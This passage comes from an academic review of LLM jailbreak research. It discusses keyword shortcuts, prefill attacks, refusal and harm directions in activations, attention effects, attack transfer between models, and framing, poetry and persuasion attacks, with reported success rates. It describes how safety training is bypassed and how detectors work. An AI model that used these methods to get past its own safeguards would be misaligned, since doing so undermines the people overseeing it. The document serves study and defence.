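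The guard model WildGuard seems to have responded to the meaning of a refusal, not just to particular words, and given it too much weight. One full refusal sentence changed 21.4% of verdicts, while its first two words alone changed 4.6% and its last three changed none. A shortcut can therefore depend on meaning and still have nothing to do with harm, so the choice isn't simply between words and harm.

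In seven of the guard models, Feng and colleagues removed much of the shortcut without retraining, by switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the internal components they had examined. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary replies. At least in these models, most of the ability to recognise harm didn't depend on the shortcut.

### Testing words and harm separately

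The clearest evidence that refusals depend on harm comes from Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, who tested all four combinations of harm and alarming words. The test was pre-registered, and Kwon fixed the list of alarming words and the labels before looking at the results. The small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B received 120 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Source | Refused | Average harm score |
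|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | AdvBench | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | AdvBench | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, with alarming words | XSTest | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, without them | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | 8% | 0.035 |

The harm score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that Kwon trained on the model's internal activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model refused harmful prompts at least as often when they lacked the alarming words, and their harm scores were no lower. It refused harmless prompts far more often when they contained alarming words, although their harm scores were still low.

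Kwon then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a refusal. If p is the probability of refusal, the result was

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + 5.12H + 2.20W,

where H is 1 for a harmful prompt, W is 1 for a prompt with alarming words, and a is a constant. By this estimate, harm multiplies the odds of refusal by e^5.12 ≈ 167, and alarming words multiply them by e^2.20 ≈ 9.

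Neither weight is precise. Because the model refused every harmful prompt, an ordinary regression would keep increasing the weight on harm without limit, so the 5.12 depends on how the fitting procedure limited it. The weight on words depends almost entirely on the harmless prompts, and the XSTest and Alpaca prompts differ in more than vocabulary. Kwon therefore treats the measured effect of alarming words as an upper bound. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) instead uses matched harmful and neutral words to measure how much each word triggers refusal.

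The 100% refusal rates can also hide an effect of wording. Suppose a model gives a prompt 5 points for a harmful goal and 2 for alarming words, and always refuses at 4 or more. Removing the words lowers a harmful prompt's score from 7 to 5, but the refusal rate stays at 100%.

Kwon's test got no answers to 120 harmful prompts that lacked alarming words, so the true rate of answering such prompts is probably below about 3/120 = 2.5%. The test could have missed a small effect of removing keywords, but it would have shown a large one, such as most harmful requests being answered.

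Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses only 63% of harmful requests even without an attack. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without, compared with 12% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. The weights were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for words. Kwon describes the effect of words on harmful prompts as real but small. If this test also used 120 prompts of each kind, the margin of error on the 7-point difference is about 12 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to almost 20 points.

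### Recognising harm without refusing

Most of Kwon's paper is about prefill attacks, which leave the prompt unchanged. The attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply, so that the model seems to have agreed already, and lets it continue. This reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In larger models from two families, refusals fell from 98% to 24% and from 100% to 15%.

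The requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under attack had an average harm score of 0.975, about the same as those it refused. Kwon points out that the attack couldn't have changed this score, because the model processes text in order and the planted words come after the prompt. But the model answered despite the high score, and the goal and wording of the prompt were unchanged, so neither a keyword shortcut nor a failure to recognise harm explains this jailbreak.

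Kwon also tested a weaker version of the attack, under which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful prompts and answered 29. This mix allowed a comparison of harm and wording as predictors of refusal. In a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered prompt, the refused prompt had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on which layer of the model the probe read. A count of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. This supports Kwon's conclusion about harm, but the sample is small and the relationship is fairly weak.

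Kwon also tested when in the reply the attack takes effect. Adding back the internal signal for harm during the first half of the reply restored refusals to 42%, about as much as adding it throughout. Adding it only during the second half restored just 6%, even at double strength.

In another experiment, Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from drawing on the planted words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked a similar amount of information from elsewhere in the prompt. In a version of the model without safety training, the same change cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. That version had no trained refusals for the attack to disable, so Kwon concludes that the attack mainly exploits a language model's general tendency to continue what it has begun. Carlini and colleagues had relied on the same tendency when their searches targeted the opening of a reply.

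An input filter would classify the prompt the same way as before the attack. The system detects the harm but fails to act on it, so better detection alone wouldn't fix the problem.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kwon found that a model refused every harmful request that lacked the listed words, but Golchin and Wetter found that models answered most harmful requests once the alarming language was removed. Differences between the models probably don't explain the conflicting results, because both studies used AdvBench and tested Qwen2.5 models. In Golchin and Wetter's test, the 7B version answered 4.35% of the original AdvBench requests and 92.27% of the rewritten ones.

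The prompts differ much more. Kwon sorted existing requests by whether they contained words from a list and didn't rewrite any. In the harmful requests without those words, the person still says openly what they want, sometimes naming a crime such as insider trading. Golchin and Wetter count "commit insider trading" as alarming language and remove it. The name of a crime is a keyword, but it is also the clearest evidence of a request's purpose, so when it is removed, the model has to infer the harm.

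Both results make sense if these models respond to harm that a prompt states openly, even without the most alarming words, but often miss harm they have to infer. The restaurant's chatbot might refuse to say what goes into the house sauce, even though the question contains no forbidden word. It might still help a customer who describes the taste and asks how to make the sauce at home.

Kwon's probe is some evidence for this explanation. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful prompts from AdvBench but only 0.49 for the unsafe questions in XSTest, which are phrased differently. Training the probe on a wider range of harmful prompts didn't solve the problem, because the retrained probe flagged 64% of the safe XSTest questions, up from 12%. The probe therefore seems to respond partly to how AdvBench phrases harmful requests.

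On this explanation, keyword evasion and over-refusal share only part of their cause. XSTest and Kwon's test both show that alarming words alone can make a model refuse a harmless question. But leaving those words out wasn't enough to make the small model that Kwon tested most closely answer an openly harmful request.

A direct test would use four versions of each harmful request: the original, one with only new words, one with only new framing, and one with both. People who didn't know the test's purpose would check that all four asked for the same help. The model should refuse perhaps two-thirds of the originals, so that the changes could raise or lower its refusal rate. If new words alone produced most of the increase that Golchin and Wetter found, the shortcut account would be largely right about jailbreaks as well as over-refusal. If most of the increase appeared only with new framing,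 their result would mainly be evidence about framing.

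## Do different attacks change the same thing inside the model?

Comparing a model's answers to different versions of a request shows which changes get past its safety training, but not how they do it. A misspelling, a made-up emergency and a meaningless suffix might all switch off the same part of the model, or each might work in its own way. If they all had the same internal effect, we would have a strong reason to treat jailbreaks as one phenomenon. Researchers can look for a shared effect in open models by recording their activations, the numbers a model calculates between reading a prompt and writing a reply.

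### The refusal direction

The usual method starts with one set of prompts that the model refuses and another that it answers. At any given point in the model, each prompt produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Researchers average the lists within each set and subtract:

d = mean activations on refused prompts − mean activations on answered prompts.

This d is the refusal direction. For a new prompt with activations h, the position along that direction is

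refusal reading = (h · d) / ‖d‖,

where h · d means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and ‖d‖ is the length of d.

Suppose the restaurant's chatbot had only two activations, which average (5, 4) on refused prompts and (2, 0) on answered ones. Then d is (3, 4), with length 5. If a plain request for the secret recipe produces activations (2.5, 2.5), its refusal reading is (7.5 + 10) / 5 = 3.5. If an attack changes the activations to (4, −2), the reading falls to (12 − 8) / 5 = 0.8.

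Arditi and colleagues made this method well known in 2024 with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found that removing the direction from a model makes it answer harmful requests, with little effect on its other abilities. Adding the direction to a model's activations can make it refuse even harmless requests. Arditi's team and several other groups, including Ball and colleagues in a 2024 study of different jailbreak types, also found that jailbreak prompts have low refusal readings, similar to those of harmless prompts that a model answers.

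These low readings are the main evidence for a common cause, but almost any successful attack should produce one, however it works. The refusal direction is whatever separates refused prompts from answered ones, and a successful jailbreak is an answered prompt. Similarly, a car that won't start has an engine speed of zero whether the battery is flat or the tank is empty. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, saying that jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts may look alike at this point in the model because the model answers both.

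### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A second reading can help tell attacks apart. Suppose the restaurant's chatbot refuses whenever its refusal reading is above 2, and a researcher also finds a harm direction for it by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones.

| Prompt | Refusal reading | Harm reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the recipe | 3.5 | 5 | Refuses |
| Request with a meaningless suffix | 0.8 | 5 | Answers |
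| Request with a persuasive story | 0.8 | 1 | Answers |

The chatbot still detects the harm when the suffix is used but answers anyway, whereas the story keeps it from detecting the harm at all. A researcher who recorded only the refusal reading would think both attacks had worked the same way.

Zhao and colleagues looked for separate signals of this kind in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat systems add markers after the user's text to show where it ends. At the last word of that text, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but after the markers they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse.

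When a model wrongly answered a harmful request, the request still looked like other harmful requests at the end of the user's text, but looked like other answered requests after the markers. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that in many cases of over-refusal the model has recognised the request as harmless.

Leaving out the closing markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This fits the idea that the refusal is computed at the markers, but refusals could also have dropped because prompts without markers are unlike anything in the models' safety training.

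Zhao and colleagues also changed the signals to test whether they affect what the model does, which groupings alone can't show. Pushing Llama 3's activations in the harm direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and pushing them in the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Pushing activations in the harm direction had much less effect on the other two models.

They then asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". If adding a direction makes a model rate the request as more harmful, the answer should be "Certainly". If it only makes the model more likely to refuse, the answer should be "No". In Qwen2, adding the harm direction changed the answers for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good evidence that the two signals are different.

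Zhao and colleagues used the signals to compare three kinds of jailbreak: automatically found suffixes, ready-made templates into which an attacker inserts a request, and requests rewritten to be persuasive. Their harm reading was the average, over the model's layers, of

cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀),

where m₁ is the mean activation for harmful prompts, m₀ is the mean for harmless ones, and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. A prompt with a reading above zero is closer to the harmful prompts. They tested this reading as a way to detect harmful prompts, and the results show how often each model still registered the harm in prompts that had jailbroken it:

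| Kind of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Suffixes almost always worked as in the second row of the restaurant example, by stopping the refusal without hiding the harm. Persuasion often worked as in the third row, especially on Llama 2. Templates left the harm reading above zero every time in two of the models but only about half the time in Qwen2, so the same kind of attack can work differently on different models.

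The percentages depend on placing the boundary at zero, and Zhao and colleagues say the best boundary may be somewhere else. The persuasive versions also reworded the request, so some may have had a low harm reading because they asked for something less harmful, not because the model misjudged them.

Still, several very different attacks leave the harm signal in place. Zhao and colleagues retrained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then answered new harmful requests, but their harm readings hardly changed. Kwon's prefill attack, which planted the first words of the reply, also left the harm score high. In the suffix, retraining and prefill attacks, the model still registers the harm but no longer acts on it, and persuasion is the clearest exception to this pattern.

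A refusal reading also can't show why a model was going to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of improper requests with refusals of questions that the model can't answer. For instance, a chatbot should decline to give a phone number for a private individual, and also for a person who doesn't exist. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four matched questions. Each set had one question that should be refused for each reason, and a similar answerable question for each of those. They tested three open models and a further-trained version of each.

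For each type, they calculated a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activations for the answerable questions from the mean for the refused ones. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean no relation. If the similarity is 0.75, each direction has a component of

√((1 + 0.75) / 2) ≈ 0.94

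along the line midway between them, and a component of about 0.35 that is specific to its type. Most of what distinguishes a refused question from an answered one is therefore the same whether the reason is harm or ignorance. When Son and colleagues translated the shared part into words, it favoured general terms of refusal such as "sorry".

The overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also sorted 80% to 86% of the knowledge questions correctly. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions sorted only 58% to 63% of the safety questions correctly, when guessing would get 50%.

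The study used plain questions, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, but it suggests a test. If a suffix works by weakening the shared part of the signal, it should also make a model more likely to invent a phone number for a person who doesn't exist. If it affects only the part specific to safety, the model should still answer that it doesn't have the number.

### Attention to the request

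Another proposed common cause is that an attack draws the model's attention away from the harmful request. As a language model writes each token, it gives a weight to every earlier token, and a larger weight means that the token has more influence. The weights add up to 1. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, added up the weights on the tokens of the harmful request and calculated

attention rate = total weight with the attack / total weight without it.

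If the request gets 40% of the attention on its own and 12% when an attack surrounds it, the rate is 0.3.

Hu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of an automated search for a suffix to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell in the other three models. The researchers then tested role-play templates and long series of example conversations, replacing different proportions of each attack's text with a placeholder. The more of the attack they left intact, the more often it succeeded and the less attention the request received.

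Any extra text would cause some of this fall in attention. Suppose a request makes up 20 of a prompt's 40 tokens and every token gets equal attention. Adding 60 tokens of any kind would cut the request's share from 50% to 20%, for an attention rate of 0.4. Hu and colleagues avoided this length effect by keeping the suffixes and the placeholder versions the same length. But a row of placeholders is unlikely to attract much attention, and an innocent story of the same length might attract as much as the attack did. Without a comparison to such a story, it is hard to tell how much of the fall is specific to jailbreaks.

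They also tried to counter the attacks by sharpening the model's attention so that it concentrates on fewer tokens, and attacks then succeeded less often. This would support their explanation if the sharpening returned the model's attention to the harmful request. But they point out that it might instead concentrate attention on the text around the request, in which case the attack would fail because the model loses track of what the user wanted and gives no useful answer.

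Hu and colleagues call the effect "universal", but all three of their attacks leave the wording of the request intact. If an attacker translates the request or turns it into a poem, the original tokens are no longer in the prompt, so the attention rate can't be calculated. They therefore didn't test keyword changes or most changes of framing.

Zhao and colleagues took the harm reading at the end of the user's text, while Hu and colleagues measured attention at the point where the model begins its reply. This difference may explain why the first study found high harm readings for suffixes even though the second found that attacks draw attention away from the request. The model could register the harm as it reads the prompt, then make little use of the request when it starts to write. If so, the two studies describe different stages of the same failure. Measuring attention and the refusal reading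 on the same prompts would show whether the attacks that draw away the most attention also reduce the refusal reading the most.

### Comparing attacks layer by layer

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so different attacks could have different effects in early layers and the same effect in later ones. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of jailbreak research with new experiments, compared the activations that different attacks produce at different depths. In an early layer, the activations from successful prompts formed a separate cluster for each attack, but in a deep layer they all lay in one region, well away from those of ordinary harmless prompts.

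These results could support either side. The separate clusters in the early layers might mean that each attack has its own mechanism, or they might reflect differences in wording, since early layers deal largely with the text itself and a request in cipher looks nothing like a long conversation. A common cause would produce the single region in the deep layer, but so could the harmful subjects and replies that all these prompts share, even if different mechanisms got them past the model's safety training. The most useful comparison would be with harmful requests that the model refused. If those lay in the same region, the region would have more to do with harm than with jailbreaks.

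Xu and colleagues also compared the model's average activations in each layer when an attack succeeded and when it failed. For most attacks, the difference was largest in the final layers. Some, including one that uses ciphers, produced a sharp change near the output. An attack that translates requests into other languages and another that rewrites templates produced a gradual change from the middle layers onwards. Attacks with the same result can therefore take effect in different layers.

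The deep-layer result and the earlier finding that jailbreak prompts resemble harmless ones can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because a refusal reading reduces thousands of activations to a single number. In the two-number example, the activations (4, −2) and (0, 1) both give a reading of 0.8, although the two points are far apart. Similarly, a jailbreak prompt and a harmless prompt can have the same refusal reading while the model represents them very differently in other respects.

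### Attribution graphs

A more detailed method traces how information passes through the model. An attribution graph maps the internal features that are active for a prompt and how strongly each one influences the others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) drew one graph for a harmless prompt and another for an attack, and measured how much the strongest paths had changed. A path's strength is the strengths of its links multiplied together. If a path has links of 0.5 and 0.4 for the harmless prompt, its strength is 0.2. If the second link falls to 0.1 under attack, the path's strength falls to 0.05, a change of 75%.

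Wagle and colleagues tried 30 attack prompts on Llama 2 7B, and four succeeded. Of the four measures they tested, only the one they call path rerouting had a statistically significant correlation with success (r = 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). The number of safety-related features that an attack suppressed had no clear relationship with success. They conclude that successful jailbreaks go around a model's safety mechanisms instead of switching them off.

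Four successes are too few to support that conclusion. In one of them, the recorded reply began by saying that it was from a responsible and ethical AI. Wagle and colleagues counted it as a success because longer versions of the reply later gave technical content. That prompt also had the highest rerouting of the four. Based on their published figures, counting it as a failure would lower the correlation to about 0.32, which would no longer be statistically significant.

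The study also can't show whether different types of attack have the same effect, because all four successful attacks were of one type. Each moved from a harmless subject to a harmful one through a linking idea. The prompts that told the model to ignore its instructions or adopt a character without rules all failed.

Two further tests gave little support. Wagle and colleagues switched off the three strongest new features in each successful attack, and the model still didn't refuse, although the paper's abstract reports that targeted interventions improved robustness. They also repeated the analysis with 500 new pairs of prompts. The rerouting measure was exactly zero for every pair, because the two prompts in a pair were about such different subjects that their graphs shared almost no features. This result shows that the method needs closely matched prompts, but it isn't evidence about how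 the attacks worked.

### Transfer between models

If the same prompt gets past several models, they might share an internal weakness. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues tuned on small open models often worked on the commercial chatbots of 2023, while Hofer and colleagues had very little success when they tried to transfer suffixes to recent ones. Xu and colleagues measured transfer for a wider range of attacks. They prepared prompts against four models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, and tried them on three open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. They also calculated the transfer ratio,

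γ = success rate on the new model / success rate on the original model.

| Kind of attack | Average success on new models | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Search for text that makes the model begin by agreeing | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| Request hidden inside another task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| Conversation over several turns | 30.6% | 0.62 |
| Translation into other languages | 19.2% | 0.95 |
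| Small changes to the surface of the text | 4.1% | 0.42 |
| Ciphers | 3.7% | 0.14 |

A high ratio doesn't mean that an attack works often. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time on a well-protected original model and 10% of the time on a weaker new one has a ratio of 2. Three attacks that the table leaves out had average ratios above 1, the highest 2.62, so they did better on the new models than on the originals. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because the original models were often better protected.

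An attack's success rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to safety. A small model may fail to read a cipher that a larger model can, and then the attack fails because the model doesn't understand the request. This fits the argument in *Jailbroken* that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough.

Attacks that used persuasion or hidden tasks transferred fairly well between models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to safety training leaving the same regions uncovered in many models. Their explanation would support the view that jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training, but we can't tell from success rates alone whether the gap looks the same inside each model.

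### Why pictures transfer less well than text

Picture attacks help show how transfer between models relates to causes inside them. Altered pictures that fool one image classifier often fool others. But Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that pictures that jailbreak one chatbot hardly ever work on others, even when the team tuned the pictures on eight models at once. A 2024 study led by Javier Rando found the same with a different type of model.

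*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that whether an attack on one model also works on another depends on what the attack changes. An attack on data changes the input, such as the words of a prompt, while an attack on representations changes the numbers inside the model. The paper argues that attacks on data can transfer because models trained on similar material respond to inputs in similar ways, but that attacks on representations usually fail to transfer because each model arranges the same information differently.

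Suppose two restaurants have chatbots that turn every prompt into two numbers, one for how secret the requested information is and one for how polite the customer is. The chatbots store these numbers in opposite orders, with secrecy first in the first chatbot. Both refuse when secrecy is above 2, so they always give the same answer. If a customer asking for a secret recipe finds a wording that lowers secrecy from 3 to 1, it works on both chatbots. If an attacker instead subtracts 2 directly from the first stored number, the first chatbot reveals the recipe, but the second still refuses because only its politeness number has changed.

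Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let the first model's output be w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is the list of weights that turns the representation into an output. The second model computes exactly the same outputs, but with its representation rotated at random. Any change to x then has the same effect on both. For an internal change that is as damaging as possible to the first model, the average size of the effect on the second, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

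√(2 / (πH)),

where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one.

They tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers as on the ones attacked. Changes to the internal layers succeeded on the attacked classifiers but did much worse on the others. In language models, they replaced part of the prompt with numbers that don't correspond to any words. These attacks rarely transferred between independently developed models, but they often transferred fully between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in extra training. The representations of those versions had cosine similarities above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

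A picture given to a chatbot is an input, like a sentence, but it acts more like a direct change to the language model's activations. This is because a small connecting network adapts the image encoder's output for the language model in the chatbots that Gupta and colleagues tested. These networks differ so much that no two chatbots they compared represented the same pictures similarly in the connecting network's output. When the researchers attacked that output instead of the picture, the attacks did transfer.

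Their most direct comparison used chatbots from the collection on which pictures had failed to transfer. They tuned text suffixes on two chatbots at a time and tested the suffixes on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the chatbots had the same underlying language model. So text can transfer where pictures don't, but not reliably.

One weakness of this explanation is that the same change to a picture counts as an attack on data for an image classifier and as something close to an attack on representations for a chatbot. To avoid fitting the labels to the results, researchers would have to measure how similar two models' representations are before testing whether an attack transfers. For example, Qi and colleagues' altered pictures worked on more than one chatbot, which Gupta and colleagues' account allows for if those chatbots represent pictures in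 similar ways. Gupta and colleagues also note that real models differ by more than a rotation and that their attacks on language models gave unstable results. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) draws less of a contrast between the two kinds of attack. It attributes the poor transfer of both text and picture jailbreaks to overfitting, meaning that the attacks depend too closely on the model they were made for.

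If Gupta and colleagues are right, transfer is poor evidence of a shared internal cause. The two models in their proof have different representations, yet every text attack on one works on the other. Successful transfer shows that two models respond to a prompt in the same way, though they may do so through different internal processes. When pictures fail to transfer, that doesn't show that the chatbots have different weaknesses either, since an attacker can make a new picture for each one. Some researchers argue that models represent things more similarly as they grow. If so, pictures that jailbreak one large chatbot should increasingly work on others, even if their developers share no code or training data.

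## Does a new framing or context change the right answer?

Comparisons between attacks usually assume that a model should still refuse every altered prompt. This assumption is reasonable for a misspelling or a synonym, which doesn't change what the person would get, but less so for a persuasive story, which might. Zhao and colleagues, for example, couldn't rule out that some of their persuasive prompts had low harm readings because they actually asked for something less harmful.

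Context can matter more than wording. A customer who swaps "recipe" for another word should get the same reply as before, but someone who truthfully says she is the restaurant's new cook probably shouldn't. The formal definition of an adversarial example assumes that an input has the same right answer as a neighbouring one, so it doesn't work when a new context changes that answer.

### Weighing a goal under different framings

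*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model of how framing could change a chatbot's decision. The model comes from research on people, who react differently to a treatment with "90% survival" than to one with "10% mortality", although the two mean the same thing.

In the model, every prompt combines a goal G with a framing F. Achieving the goal brings rewards r and penalties b on several considerations, such as usefulness and secrecy. The framing sets the weight ω(F) that each consideration gets. The chatbot complies if

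ω(F) · (r − b) > U,

where U is a threshold that it learned in training.

Suppose the restaurant's chatbot has a threshold of U = 0 and considers only usefulness and secrecy. Giving away the recipe has payoffs r − b = (3, −4). The owner wants the two considerations to count equally, and a plain question gives them weights of (0.5, 0.5). The score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = −0.5, so the chatbot refuses. A customer then puts the same question into a cheerful story about a family dinner, which shifts the weights to (0.7, 0.3). The score rises to 0.9 and the chatbot complies, although revealing the recipe harms the owner just as much as it would have before. This resembles competing objectives, except that the story changes the weights instead of making the answer more useful.

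Now suppose the person asking really is the new cook. The owner loses much less if the chatbot tells her, so the payoffs are (3, −1). With the original weights, the score is 1.0, and the chatbot is right to comply.

| Who asks, and how | Weights | True payoffs | Chatbot's score | Chatbot | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, plain question | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, −4) | −0.5 | Refuses | Refuse |
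| Customer, inside a story | (0.7, 0.3) | (3, −4) | 0.9 | Complies | Refuse |
| New cook, who says so | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, −1) | 1.0 | Complies | Comply |
| Rival who claims to be the cook | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, −4) | 1.0 | Complies | Refuse |

In the last row the weights are right, but the chatbot has used the cook's payoffs for a rival.

The model in *Hiding in Plain Text* covers only the first two rows, because its payoffs depend only on the goal and a change of framing can affect only the weights. Farzam and colleagues say other factors would be easy to add, but leave them out. One could treat the cook's request as a different goal from the rival's, but then the goal would depend on who is asking, which the text of a prompt can't establish.

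They also assume that chatbots decide this way, without measuring it. Nobody has extracted the rewards, penalties or weights from a real chatbot, and any successful reframing can be explained afterwards by saying that the weights must have changed. The model is still useful for separating attacks that distort a decision from facts that change what the decision should be.

### Detecting a suspicious framing

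Farzam and colleagues tested whether a program could separate goal from framing in a model's activations. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing harmful and harmless prompts, sometimes keeping the goal and changing the framing, and sometimes the reverse. They also included each goal as a bare request, for a total of 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network to turn an open model's activations into two shorter lists of numbers. They trained it to make the first list similar for prompts with the same goal and the second similar for prompts with the same framing.

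They measured the separation with

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

If sorting the prompts by goal accounts for 37% of the variation in a list, η² is 0.37. Ideally, each list would have a high η² for its own factor and one near zero for the other.

| Model | Goal list, sorted by goal | Goal list, sorted by framing | Framing list, sorted by framing | Framing list, sorted by goal |
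|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The separation is only partial. In Llama 3, the framing list reflects the framing only slightly more than it reflects the goal. Part of the overlap may be chance, because sorting even random numbers into many small groups accounts for some of their variation. The set appears to contain 983 goals, so if the calculation covered all 6,269 prompts, grouping by goal would account for about 982 / 6,268 ≈ 0.16 of the variation by chance alone. Farzam and colleagues didn't aim for complete separation, since some goals make no sense in some framings.

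Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing list. It learns the usual range of framings from about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags any prompt well outside that range. The version that first picks the most informative layer classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly across eight open models, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector, JBShield. A simpler version that always uses the last layer was more accurate than JBShield on seven of the models but classified only 58% of prompts correctly on Llama 2. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the prompts, so the detector may do worse on framings that people invent.

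At this threshold, the filter blocks about 5% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the filter would block about 50 harmless prompts for every jailbreak it caught.

This kind of detector also can't distinguish true claims from false ones. If the new cook and a rival pretending to be the new cook type the same sentence, it will produce the same activations and the same score.

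### Poetry

Putting a request in verse changes almost nothing except its style. A customer who asked for the sauce recipe in rhyming couplets would be asking for the same information as one who asked in prose, so the owner would want the chatbot to refuse both.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 commercial and open models with harmful requests in verse. Human-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and poems a program made from existing requests succeeded about 43% of the time. Both did far better than requests in prose. The success rate was above 90% for some companies' models, and the attack worked on subjects as different as weapons, manipulation and hacking.

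The 43% figure is more useful for judging the effect of style because a program converted existing requests into poems, so each poem can be compared with its prose original. The researchers selected the hand-written poems, and a skilled writer may do more than add metre. However, converting a request into a poem can make it so unclear that a vague reply seems to answer it.

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) notes that the poetry study was a preprint that had not yet been peer-reviewed. It interprets the results as guardrails failing to recognise harmful intent in any style other than plain instructional prose. The tests date from 2025, so current models may have different rates. If the requests kept their goals when written as poems, though, every successful jailbreak was an error, because nothing in the verse gave the models a reason to answer.

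### Persuasion

A persuasive prompt often adds a claim about the user or the situation. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making a regulated drug or chemical. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that didn't.

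They tried every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two kinds of prompt, with 500 conversations for each:

3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000.

Overall, the models complied in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What the prompt adds | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert is asking | 25% | 35% |
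| Commitment | The model has already granted an easier request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Other people do the same | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, because the size of each principle's effect depended heavily on its wording.

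The control rates support this warning. Every row covers the same models and substances, yet the controls range from 19% to 57%, a 38-point gap that is larger than the effect of any of the seven principles. Judging by Meincke and colleagues' example, the control for commitment was the bare request, which the models complied with 47% of the time. They complied less often with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Persuasion helped compared with a similar prompt that lacked it, but an attacker might have done better with the bare request.

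Two choices in the study also affect the overall rates. After a pilot test, the researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so wording could change the result. They also counted partial help. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the 35.3% and 51.3% include any conversation in which a model complied "in some capacity", so a reply could count even if it named the chemicals but left out the quantities. An automated judge rated the replies, and human raters who checked 70 of them mostly agreed with it.

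Commitment had the largest effect. It consists of making an easier request first and involves no claim. The average rise for the other techniques is about 12 percentage points, from 34% to 46%.

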